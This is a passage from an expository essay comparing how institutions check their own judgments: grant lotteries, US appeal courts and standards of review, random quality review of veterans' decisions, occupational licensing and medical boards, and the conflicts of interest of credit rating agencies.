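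One German foundation addressed that problem by holding the lottery before peer review. Applicants for its teaching-innovation grants first submitted an outline of at most 1,500 characters, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025). Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, and the estimated cost of the whole process fell. However, a lottery held before review rejects good and bad ideas at the same rate.

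Applicants may also find it easier to lose a draw than to be rejected by a panel. The British Academy's chief executive has noted that rejected applicants are more accepting, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). In New Zealand, applicants favoured randomisation by about two to one, but Campus Morning Mail notes that support was higher among those who had won.

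Much less is known about the research itself. For several years, the Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder, chose some of its vetted proposals by jury and others by lot. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* reports no difference between the two groups in publications or patent applications, but these counts don't measure how bold or important a project was.

Lotteries also let researchers test whether a grant does any good, because chance alone separates winners from losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 entrants in the New Zealand draw for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. But the 95% interval for publications ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so a grant could have cut a researcher's output by a third or raised it by almost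 two-fifths. The comparison also can't show whether a lottery chooses better or worse projects than a panel, because everyone in it had entered the same lottery.

The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because its grants last up to two years and a three-year trial was too short to assess their results. Stafford (2025) lists outcomes that such trials should measure, including the quality and innovativeness of projects and the effort applicants and reviewers put in. Funders have so far reported mostly on the number and diversity of their applicants.

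### The case against

Wang has the best evidence that a lottery wastes information. He studied 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, and compared ways of choosing which to accept if the conference had a few more places. The papers with the highest average scores had more citations than papers picked at random, so the scores still carried some information even among rejected papers.

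But Wang's lottery drew from every rejected paper, including the hopeless ones. Funders draw from proposals that have passed a quality check, or from a narrow band around the funding line, where the proposals differ less in quality. His result is a good argument against large lotteries but a weaker one against breaking ties by chance.

Reviewers also still decide which proposals enter a lottery. If they mark down the most novel ones, as they may have done in the medical school's grant competition, some of those will never reach the draw. A lower threshold would let in more novel proposals, but also more weak ones.

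*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that playing down peer review could damage public trust in research funding and frustrate scientists who want merit to decide. In surveys that Wang cites, scientists rejected purely random funding but accepted a draw after peer review, so most do seem to want merit to decide at least partly.

### Overruling the panel

A funder that distrusts its panel's ranking can also let someone overrule it. NIH staff have long done this on a small scale. In 2003–2007, 13% of the standard research grants the NIH funded had scores worse than the payline, according to a government audit that Fang and colleagues cite. Li and Agha found that the most extreme exceptions, the roughly 1% of funded grants with a percentile worse than 50, did better than their scores suggested. NIH staff appear to have known something about these grants that the scores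 didn't reflect. However, they made such exceptions rarely and could pick the most promising cases.

Another version, the golden ticket, lets one reviewer save a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers this power since 2017, and the NSF has proposed trials in its 2027 budget request. The rationale is that averaging scores can hide the opinion of a single reviewer who has seen something the others missed. Wang tested this on the rejected ICLR papers by picking those whose highest score most exceeded their second-highest. With extra places equal to 10% of the year's acceptances, these papers ranked about as high in later citations as papers drawn at random, while papers with the highest average scores ranked nearly eight percentile points higher. A real golden ticket might do better, since a reviewer who can use it only once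 would presumably save it for an exceptional proposal.

In the United States, political appointees can now overrule panels too. President Trump's executive order of August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, requires senior appointees to review new discretionary grants and check that they fit the agency's priorities and, where relevant, advance the president's policies. Agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice, and the order forbids appointees to defer to it routinely. They can therefore refuse an application that its panel ranked first, for reasons unrelated to its science. Federal law still requires the NIH to put applications through peer review, though appointees there can disregard the panel's ranking.

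The good results from NIH staff's exceptions don't carry over to appointees who block projects on policy grounds. The staff were adding projects they thought the panel had underrated, and researchers could later count the papers. These appointees aren't trying to improve on the panel's scientific judgment, and if a blocked project would have succeeded, there will usually be no results to show it.

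## Appeal courts: correcting other judges

An appeal court can overrule the judge who first decided a case, but only if someone appeals, and it usually has to explain its decision in writing. In the United States, appeal judges normally work from the trial record (the transcripts, the exhibits and the judge's rulings) and hear no witnesses or new evidence. The person appealing has to point to a particular mistake in that record.

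Even after finding a mistake, appeal judges let the decision stand if the mistake made no difference to the result. They call this harmless error. When a trial has violated a defendant's constitutional rights, prosecutors usually have to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the violation didn't contribute to the verdict. Prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, so appeals can correct wrongful convictions but not wrongful acquittals.

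### Three standards of review

How closely appeal judges look at a decision depends on what kind of decision it is. American courts use three main standards.

| Standard | What it covers | What the appeal judges ask |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh ("de novo") review | Questions of law, such as what a statute means | What is the right answer? |
| Clear error | A judge's findings of fact, such as whether a witness was telling the truth | Are we firmly convinced that this finding is wrong? |
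| Abuse of discretion | Judgment calls, such as the length of a sentence | Could a reasonable judge have decided this? |

Appeal courts defer even more to juries. When a defendant argues that the evidence was too weak, the court upholds the conviction if any reasonable juror could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

Appeal judges defer on facts mainly because the trial judge or jury watched the witnesses, while appeal judges only read what they said. Weighing the evidence again would mean deciding every case twice, the second time with less information. Appeal judges are better placed to decide questions of law because there are usually three of them and they have more time to read and argue. A statute also ought to mean the same thing in every courtroom. Judgment calls may have no single right answer, so appeal judges overturn only unreasonable decisions.

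Appeal judges uphold a ruling on the law only if they agree with it, but they may uphold a finding of fact that they think is probably wrong.

### Letting the losers choose

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that an appeals court can be a cheaper way for a government to reduce judicial mistakes than better trials, because losing parties often know whether the court made a mistake. If those with good grounds are more likely to appeal, the higher court can concentrate on a small number of cases that contain many of the mistakes.

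Suppose that winning an appeal is worth V to the loser, that bringing one costs c, and that the appeal court overturns wrong decisions with probability p and right ones with a lower probability q. Only losers with good grounds will appeal if

qV < c < pV

Suppose winning an appeal is worth $100,000 (V), and the appeal court reverses 60% of the wrong decisions it hears (p) and 10% of the correct ones (q). A loser whom the court wronged can expect to gain $60,000 from an appeal, and one who deserved to lose can expect $10,000. If an appeal costs $30,000, only the losers who were wronged will appeal. Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, the appeal court will hear 100 cases and correct 60 mistakes.

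An imperfect appeal court can increase the number of wrong outcomes if too many people use it. If appeals were free, all 1,000 losers would appeal. The court would still correct 60 mistakes, but it would overturn 90 correct decisions, leaving 130 wrong outcomes, up from 100 before the appeals.

Shavell's model assumes that losers can recognise a mistake and afford to appeal, and that appeal judges are better than chance at telling right decisions from wrong ones. It also assumes that these judges consider only what happened at trial. Edward Schwartz challenged this assumption in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. If only people with good grounds appeal, a judge who knows this could reverse every decision without reading the case, but then every loser would appeal. Real judges are supposed to decide on the record, so I find Shavell's assumption reasonable here.

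The other assumptions are weaker. A poor defendant facing a long sentence gets a free lawyer for the first appeal and could gain years of freedom, so even a guilty one has little reason not to appeal. In civil courts, people without lawyers may not know that a judge has made a mistake. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that where so many people represent themselves, due process requires courts to manage the accuracy of their own decisions, as well as provide procedures for those able to use them.

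Appeals may prevent mistakes as well as correct them. In Shavell's model (*The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, 2006), the threat of an appeal keeps judges from straying too far from what society wants, and if judges anticipate appeals well, few need to happen. Other economists have modelled the opposite effect, in which trial judges take less care because someone else will catch their mistakes.

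### Same file, different judge

If appeals made judges' decisions consistent, different judges should decide the same case similarly. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) tested this by asking 50 federal judges to sentence defendants from the same 20 case files. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. For a bank robber, they ranged from five years to eighteen. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

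The judges worked from paper and their sentences sent nobody to prison, so they may have taken less care than usual. But appeals could have done little about such differences in real cases, because in 1974 federal appeal courts rarely changed a sentence that was within the legal limits. Congress has since introduced sentencing guidelines and allowed appeals against sentences. The guidelines are now only advisory, though, and appeal judges review sentence length for abuse of discretion. Sentences still differ between judges, and *Seeing Justice Done*, by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, reports a 24-month difference between judges' average prison sentences at the federal courthouse in Washington.

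*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared asylum officials in the same office who had each decided many claims by people from the same country. The two judges mentioned earlier, who granted 5% and 88% of claims, both sat in Miami and were deciding claims by Colombians. Clerks often assign cases at random, so it is very unlikely that one judge got the stronger claims.

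Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that an applicant's chances also depended heavily on the judge's gender and previous career, and on whether the applicant had a lawyer. The effect of lawyers is harder to interpret, because lawyers may prefer to take strong cases.

Appeals didn't remove these differences. The study covered four levels of decision, including an administrative appeal board and the federal appeal courts, and Taylor notes in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* that it documented disparities across the system. Part of the reason may be that appeal judges defer to the original judge on questions of fact, and many asylum claims depend on one such question, whether the applicant is believable. If a strict judge disbelieves one applicant and a lenient judge believes another with much the same story, appeal judges can uphold both decisions.

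Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training and more effective, independent appeals, but not quotas for how many claims a judge should grant. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration-law scholar, cautions against drastic responses in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* and suggests that people sometimes have to live with inconsistency.

### What reversal rates count

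The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a higher court overturns. In the U.S. federal appeal courts, excluding one specialised court, it was 7.9% in the year to 30 September 2025 (U.S. Courts, 2025). The rate was 11.5% in civil cases between private parties and 7.5% in criminal cases. These figures count a decision as affirmed even if the court reversed part of it.

The criminal figure is unusually high because of one court. The appeal court for Washington, D.C., reversed 153 of its 176 criminal cases, probably because President Trump had pardoned people convicted over the 2021 attack on the Capitol while their appeals were pending. Without that court, the figure would be 5.4%.

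The cases that reach a court aren't typical, so we can't conclude that trial judges get about 92% of their decisions right. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), which is about trials. When both sides can predict the result, they usually settle to save money, so the cases that reach court are mostly close ones. If both sides have equally good information and the same amount at stake, plaintiffs should win about half of these, whether the law generally favours them or not.

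Appealed cases are selected in a similar way. In the invented example above, the reversal rate would be 60% if an appeal cost $30,000 and 15% if appeals were free, even though the trial judges made the same mistakes. The actual rate is far below 50%, which suggests that many losing parties appeal with little hope of winning. The rate is also lower because appeal courts defer to trial judges.

Supreme Court justices choose which cases to hear, and a case normally needs the votes of four of the nine. The court reversed 74.6% of the decisions it ruled on in the 2024–25 term and has averaged 71.4% since 2007, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*. Because the cases are selected, these rates don't show how often lower courts are wrong in general.

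Comparing regions has the same problem. In 2015, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had the highest reversal rate of any federal appeal court, at 18.3%, and the Tenth had the lowest, at 4.7% (Stanzione, *Federal Appeals Court Reversal Rates Show Disparities*, 2016). By 2025 the Seventh Circuit's rate was 8.2%, close to the average. Its trial judges may have improved, its appeal judges may have become more deferential, or different people may have appealed.

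### Innocent people on appeal

DNA testing has occasionally made it possible to check whether courts caught wrongful convictions, which reversal rates alone can't show. *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) examined the cases of the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests exonerated after their convictions. Written decisions survive from the appeals and later challenges of 133 of them. Courts had reversed 18 of these 133 convictions, or 14%.

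To see whether judges had sensed that these people were innocent, Garrett matched each of the 121 who hadn't been on death row with a randomly chosen case from the same state and period, involving the same crimes but no DNA test.

| | Later exonerated | Matched cases |
|---|---|---|
| Court reversed the conviction | 11 of 121 (9%) | 12 of 121 (10%) |
| Court ruled that an error was harmless* | 32% | 26% |
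| Court called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming"* | 10% | 8% |

*For the exonerated, these rows also include 12 death-penalty cases.

Innocent people did no better on appeal than the others, and judges were about as likely to call the evidence against the innocent overwhelming. Seven of the 12 innocent people sentenced to death won reversals, but courts overturn about two-thirds of all death-penalty judgments.

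The comparison is limited because some people in the matched group may also have been innocent, and there were too few reversals to rule out a real difference of several percentage points. The sample also leaves out innocent people freed on appeal, because they never needed a DNA test to clear them, so appeals may help the innocent more often than these figures suggest. Of the 18 people in the sample who won reversals, new juries convicted 12 again, and DNA cleared the other six before they could be retried.

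Still, the study shows that appeals did little about the evidence that had misled juries. Mistaken eyewitnesses had helped convict 79% of the 200. Twenty-nine people argued on appeal that the police had used suggestive methods to get an identification, and none won on that ground. Sixty argued that the evidence was too weak to support the verdict, and one won. Sixteen asked for a new trial under state rules on newly discovered evidence, and all failed.

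Judges sometimes recognized weak evidence. Eleven of the 18 reversals concerned the reliability of the prosecution's evidence, and when a court remarked that a case was weak, it often reversed. But many of the exonerated never challenged the facts, perhaps because such challenges are expensive and rarely succeed.

### Checking decisions before they go out

An institution can also check its judges' work without waiting for an appeal. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed claims for disability and other benefits, had staff lawyers review a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When the lawyers found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct it before the decision went out.

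Because cases were selected for review at random, the effect of review could be measured as in an experiment. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court found fault with the decision.

The Board nevertheless told Congress that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. When reviewers passed a decision as error-free and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). Because veterans choose which decisions to appeal, that figure isn't the error rate for all approved decisions. The random comparison is better evidence because this selection affected both groups.

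The rules help explain the failure. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) that reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors. Judges could ignore a reviewer's memo, and the Board didn't track whether anyone fixed the mistake. In one part of the Board's caseload in 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts, so the review would have changed only about one draft in twelve even if judges had corrected every error. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back were that the Board hadn't explained its decision adequately. Whether an explanation is adequate is easy to debate, so reviewers could easily let these errors through.

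The Board's partial defence is that the court rarely reverses the result itself, and that government lawyers often agree to take a case back without a judge ruling on it. But Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme probably failed by design, because every error reviewers recorded lowered the accuracy rate the Board wanted to report. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues), whose lead author once ran the review office, argues that internal management has to be combined with pressure from courts and oversight by the people affected.

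This result doesn't show that checking drafts can't work, because stricter reviewers might have done better, especially if the Board had judged them by later appeals instead of its own accuracy rate. GAO reports that by July 2025 the Board was tracking whether its judges said they would correct the errors. The Board still refused to study how consistently they decide cases, arguing that judges should be independent.

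### Written reasons and precedent

Written reasons let a higher court check how a judge reached a decision, and help the losing party see whether an appeal is worthwhile. About 95% of federal appeal decisions in the year to September 2025 included reasons, according to U.S. Courts.

A judge's reasons can be persuasive and still be wrong. Earl Washington, an intellectually disabled man, falsely confessed to a murder in Virginia and spent years on death row. In 1993, a federal appeal court noted that he had supplied details of the crime "without prompting" and seemed to know it as someone who had been there would. DNA evidence later cleared him, and a jury in a civil case found that a police investigator had fabricated the confession. The court's reasoning was sensible if the police were telling the truth, and the record gave the judges little way to discover that they weren't. But because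 the judges had written down what convinced them, others could later see where they went wrong.

Published reasons can also become precedent. A federal appeal court's published ruling on a point of law binds the trial judges in its region and its own later panels, unless the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it. One correction can therefore settle hundreds of later cases, unlike a referee's report on one paper. But only about 14% of federal appeal decisions are published, and the rest don't bind later panels.

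Precedent makes judges more consistent, but it also spreads mistakes. If an appeal court misreads a statute, every judge below it has to repeat the error. Appeal courts in other regions don't have to follow that reading, and if they reach a different answer, the Supreme Court may step in to resolve the conflict. It can do this only occasionally, so the regional courts' decisions are usually final. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) counts 68 argued cases decided in each of the Supreme Court's 2023 and 2024 terms.

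### How panel members affect one another

Panels, usually of three judges, decided all but 42 of the 24,318 federal appeals that U.S. Courts counted in the same year. If three judges each had a 70% chance of being right and voted independently, the majority would be right 78% of the time. But panel members discuss the case and comment on each other's drafts, so their votes aren't independent.

In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (2004), Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Lisa Ellman found that judges' votes in many areas of law varied with the party of the presidents who had appointed their colleagues. Judges voted more in line with the usual views of their own appointing president's party when both colleagues were appointees of the same party, and less so when both were appointees of the other. In abortion and death-penalty cases, judges' votes followed their own party but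 hardly depended on who sat beside them, perhaps because their convictions were too strong to be swayed.

Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin found a similar effect of gender in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010). In sex-discrimination cases, male judges were about ten percentage points less likely than comparable female judges to side with the plaintiff. Men who sat with a woman were more likely to side with the plaintiff than men on all-male panels were.

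A judge may change their vote because a colleague knows something the judge doesn't, or to avoid writing a dissent that won't change the result. As with scientific committees, the votes alone can't show which happened.

Judges who disagree with a ruling can at least publish a dissent. In Garrett's DNA cases, judges commented on the weakness of the prosecution's case in 19 dissents from rulings against people who were later exonerated.

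## Licensing boards: certifying the person instead of the work

Licensing boards judge the worker, whereas journals, grant panels and appeal courts judge one piece of work at a time. Nobody could check every medical consultation or fuse box repair, and the customer often can't tell a good job from a bad one. A board decides once whether someone is fit to practise, lets them work largely unchecked for decades, and can take the licence away if something goes badly wrong.

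Licensing a person takes less work than checking each job, because one decision covers thousands of later jobs, but it also makes mistakes last longer. A board that approves a weak surgeon may be letting through a whole career of poor operations, whereas a referee's mistake lets through only one paper. A licence also shows only that its holder met a minimum standard, so patients can't use it to tell the best surgeon in a city from the worst.

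About one in five employed American adults has an occupational licence, including doctors and lawyers but also barbers and truck drivers. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) models the main economic argument for licensing. Customers can't tell which workers have trained, so they pay according to the average level of training in the occupation. A worker who trains bears the cost but can't charge more, so too few people train. Licensing can solve this by making everyone train, if the training is worth what it costs.

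### Training, exams and supervised practice

Applicants typically have to complete a training programme and pass an exam. A truck driver must pass a medical exam, a knowledge test and a road test, while an electrician spends years in classes and an apprenticeship. Most American doctors finish medical school, pass the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and treat patients under supervision as residents.

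A licensing board can't determine whether someone will be a good doctor, so it gives them a written exam, which has an answer key even though most of a doctor's work does not. Supervisors see residents doing the real job, but their ratings are expert opinions, which can be biased and noisy just as a referee's report can.

### Setting the pass mark

Even with an answer key, the board must decide how many correct answers are enough to pass. A common way is the Angoff method, which the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just competent, and each panelist estimates the probability that this candidate would get each question right. The sum of a panelist's estimates is the score they expect the candidate to get, and the average of those sums is the pass mark.

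Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Question 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Question 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Question 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Question 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected score | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The average is 3.0 out of 5, so the pass mark is 60%. Judge B alone would have set it at 50% and judge C at 70%. The three judges' marks have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the standard error is about 6 points for an average of three judges and about 3 points for an average of twelve.

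Many panels then discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did on each question, and revise their estimates. As with grant panels, they may end up agreeing more without becoming more accurate.

Errors in the pass mark are also hard to notice. Everyone who takes the exam faces the same mark, so an overly strict panel fails too many people without producing inconsistent results. A board would have to let those people practise to find out whether they would have been dangerous.

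### Do doctors with better scores have healthier patients?

Boards can at least check whether scores predict results among the people who do practise. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) examined this question for certification, a further credential in a specialty, separate from the licence. It followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after hospital inpatients. It compared their scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine's certification exam and their ratings from the end of residency with the outcomes of 455,120 hospital stays by older patients.

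Patients of doctors who had scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days, and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted in that time, than patients of doctors who had scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of patients died within a week, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 stays. Gray and colleagues adjusted for patients' characteristics and compared doctors within the same hospital, so the results are less likely to be explained by high scorers working in better hospitals. After 30 days, the gap in deaths had shrunk to 3.5% and the gap in readmissions had disappeared.

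The supervisors' ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Doctors with high overall ratings had 2.7% more patient deaths within seven days than those with low ratings, with a 95% interval from 5.2% fewer to 10.6% more, so a benefit as large as the exam's is unlikely. The ratings may have failed to predict outcomes because supervisors in different hospitals use the rating scale differently, as NIH reviewers did with theirs.

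*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found, however, that ratings of residents' professionalism and communication predicted how patients described those doctors in their first year of working alone. Supervisors may be better at judging what patients also see, such as whether a doctor listens, than at predicting who will miss a diagnosis.

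More recent evidence supports the link between knowledge and survival. ABIM (2025), the board that runs the certification exam, reports a study of more than 260,000 hospital stays that used results from its continuing assessment for established doctors. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter again had an 8% lower risk of death within seven days. Older studies that only compared certified doctors with uncertified ones gave mixed results. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a study of 101,251 heart-attack patients in which certified doctors were more likely to give the recommended care, but their patients were no less likely to die. Another study of heart attacks found lower mortality among certified doctors' patients.

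Individual doctors account for only a small part of the differences in patients' survival, so no exam could predict most of those differences. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, differences between doctors accounted for 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying, and differences between hospitals accounted for 12%.

These results are stronger evidence for using the exams than for where their pass marks are set. Gray and colleagues compared the top quarter of doctors with the bottom quarter, but a board needs to know what would happen if it let in people who had narrowly failed.

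### Does licensing raise quality?

Even a good exam might not improve the service people get. Licensing can remove the worst workers and make the others train, but it also makes the service scarcer and more expensive, so some customers will do without or find a cheaper, worse substitute. Licensed workers also face less competition, so they may take less care.

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwives. Before states required licences, anyone could work as a midwife, and most women gave birth at home with a single attendant. States introduced the requirement at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares changes in maternal deaths in states that adopted a law with changes elsewhere, and finds that licensing reduced deaths by 7–8%. Since about 650 mothers died per 100,000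 births, that is around 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births.

States with new laws might also have been improving hygiene in general, so Anderson and colleagues checked deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth. The laws had no apparent effect on either. Maternal deaths also did not start to fall in the year before a law came in.

The size of the effect is a little harder to accept. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if only their patients benefited, those patients' risk of death fell by about 18%. By 1935, midwives attended at most 13%. The same overall reduction would then have required their patients' risk to fall by more than half, so perhaps most of the benefit came early.

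The study also can't show which part of licensing worked. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence, with no exam. California required a recognised midwifery school and an exam, and New York City required 20 deliveries under a physician's supervision. Several states also banned midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and those bans alone may have saved lives.

Licensing looks much less useful for home repairs. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large website where people hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. The data covered more than a million requests for work posted in 2015, according to the building-trade magazine JLC. The site checked workers' licences and began displaying them at different times, which let the researchers see how customers reacted to a licence. Customers responded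 more to reviews and prices than to licences. A 2020 version of the study also found that stricter licensing rules went with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or more customers returning to the site.

Reviews, however, only measure what customers notice. Someone who hires an electrician can see whether the lights work and the electrician was polite, but not whether the wiring behind the wall will start a fire in ten years. So the result is good evidence that stricter rules didn't make customers happier, but weaker evidence that they didn't make the work safer.

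Kleiner and Soltas studied occupations that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistants and opticians. They estimate that licensing one of these occupations raises wages by 15%, cuts employment by 29% and reduces the total value that workers and customers get from the trade by about 12%. Customers value the licensed service more, but the extra value offsets only 80% of the rise in price. Workers lose more than customers do, because higher pay makes up for only about 60% of the cost of the extra training.

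Kleiner and Soltas measure quality by what people are willing to pay, assuming that customers judge quality correctly and that bad work harms nobody else. They acknowledge that licensing may be justified where those assumptions fail, for example when a homeowner underestimates the risk of hiring a handyman to do electrical work.

They also warn that their main result doesn't apply to medicine or law, which every state licenses. Extending their estimates to such occupations suggests that licensing raises what customers are willing to pay by 50%, enough to make it worthwhile. That is a large extrapolation, though, because no state has an unlicensed medical profession for comparison.

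### Why the results differ

The midwifery laws covered work in which a bad midwife could kill, and mothers had little way of knowing in advance who carried infection. The leading cause of maternal death was puerperal fever, an infection of the reproductive tract, and even simple training in cleanliness could reduce it. Customers on the home-repair site could read reviews, and the worst work usually cost them only money.

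The starting point also mattered. Midwifery went from no regulation to some, whereas most modern studies compare strict rules with looser ones. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of US Air Force recruits in which those from states with the strictest dental licensing had no better teeth than other recruits, though basic dental work cost more in those states. Dentists everywhere already had years of training, so there were fewer incompetent dentists for stricter rules to exclude.

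Licensing laws sometimes open an occupation to more workers. Kiser, an economist, used birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study American states that began to license midwives who weren't nurses. These laws gave mothers more choice, and home births rose by 20–30%. She found little effect on the health of mothers or babies. Whether licensing helps therefore depends partly on whom customers would have hired without it.

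### Taking a licence away

After issuing a licence, a medical board mostly relies on others to report problems. Boards learn of them from patients' complaints, other states and malpractice payments, and some investigate any doctor with a certain number of settlements in a given period, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). A board may never learn of doctors whose mistakes nobody recognises.

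State medical boards differ widely in how often they take serious action against doctors. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report by Oshel and Steinbrook for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors, while neighbouring Indiana's took 0.17. The report counted actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as suspending a licence, but not probation. Ohio took 290 such actions over the three years and Indiana took 16, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

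Oshel and Steinbrook attribute the differences to the boards because they see no reason to think that doctors are worse in one state than another. Delaware's record supports them. In a study of 2010–2014, Delaware had 2.71 major actions per 1,000 doctors, against a national average of 1.15. This was the highest rate among the states listed by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. By 2021–2023 Delaware was near the bottom. Its doctors are unlikely to have improved that much, though the state is small and the two studies may not have counted exactly the same actions. According to The Hospitalist, the 2010–2014 study also found that neither the malpractice climate nor the supply of doctors explained the differences between states.

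The gaps persisted in Public Citizen's ranking for 2023–2025, with Indiana still last and Georgia next to last, according to *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026). Georgia's board licenses around 55,000 physicians and took about 13 serious actions a year. Its director blames a shortage of legal and investigative staff, and the state spends much of the licence fee revenue on other things. Some of the variation between boards may therefore come from their budgets, not from how they judge the same evidence.

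Nobody knows the right rate of discipline. As with the asylum judges in Miami, the differences between boards suggest that some are getting cases wrong, but don't show which ones. John Harris, who worked on the 2010–2014 study, concludes only that no state should want to be at either extreme (Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*).

Individual cases can show when a board was slow. Hiruko (2026) reports in *An OB-GYN Was Repeatedly Accused of Sexual Misconduct* that four patients complained to Washington's medical commission between 2022 and 2024 of sexual misconduct by the same obstetrician. The commission filed charges in April 2025. The complaints are allegations, but the commission had already received all four when he saw a fifth woman that February, and she later complained too.

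### Boards run by the profession

Members of a profession know its work best, so states usually put them on its licensing board. Georgia's medical board has 13 physicians and two members of the public. But practitioners also gain from keeping competitors out, and they may sympathise with a colleague who could lose their career.

Doctors campaigned against midwives with mixed motives. In the early 1900s they blamed midwives for puerperal fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. But studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political power to respond. Anderson and colleagues still found that the licensing laws saved lives, so a profession can push for a useful rule partly out of self-interest.

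North Carolina's dental board is a clearer case of a profession protecting its business. The board had six dentists, one dental hygienist and one consumer, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners* (2015). When non-dentists began whitening teeth for less money, dentists complained. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and related businesses to stop and warning of possible criminal charges, and the whiteners left the market (Midpage).

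The Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case against the board, which argued that it was exempt because it was a state agency. The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) rejected that defence, holding that a board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it.

States can still let dentists regulate dentistry, as long as someone else reviews what they do. But an official who isn't a dentist may find it hard to tell whether a restriction protects patients or only dentists' incomes, and will probably need a dentist's advice to decide.

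## Credit raters and auditors paid by those they judge

Credit rating agencies have a conflict of interest, as did the dentists on North Carolina's board, who had a stake in keeping competitors out. The borrower usually pays the agency that rates it, which gives the agency a reason to please the borrower. The three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, estimate how likely companies and governments are to repay their bonds. An analyst studies the borrower's accounts and plans, some of them confidential, and proposes a rating to a committee, which votes on it. The agency then publishes a grade, from AAA for the safest bonds down to D for those in default, and reviews it as circumstances change. Most grades are split into three notches, such as BBB+, BBB and BBB−. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are called "investment grade". Regulators often let banks and insurers hold less capital against bonds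 with better ratings.

Unlike most of the judgments described so far, credit ratings can eventually be checked against outcomes, because some borrowers default. But it takes many bonds to show that an agency is lenient. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, cite S&P figures showing that 0.51% of BBB bonds default within three years, compared with 1.17% of BBB− bonds. If a single BBB bond defaults, the agency may have been wrong or the investors may have been unlucky. In good years, hardly any borrowers default, so even a very lenient agency looks accurate.

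### When borrowers began to pay

Credit rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. But subscribers could easily share them, and borrowers were willing to pay because a rating makes a bond easier to sell. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974.

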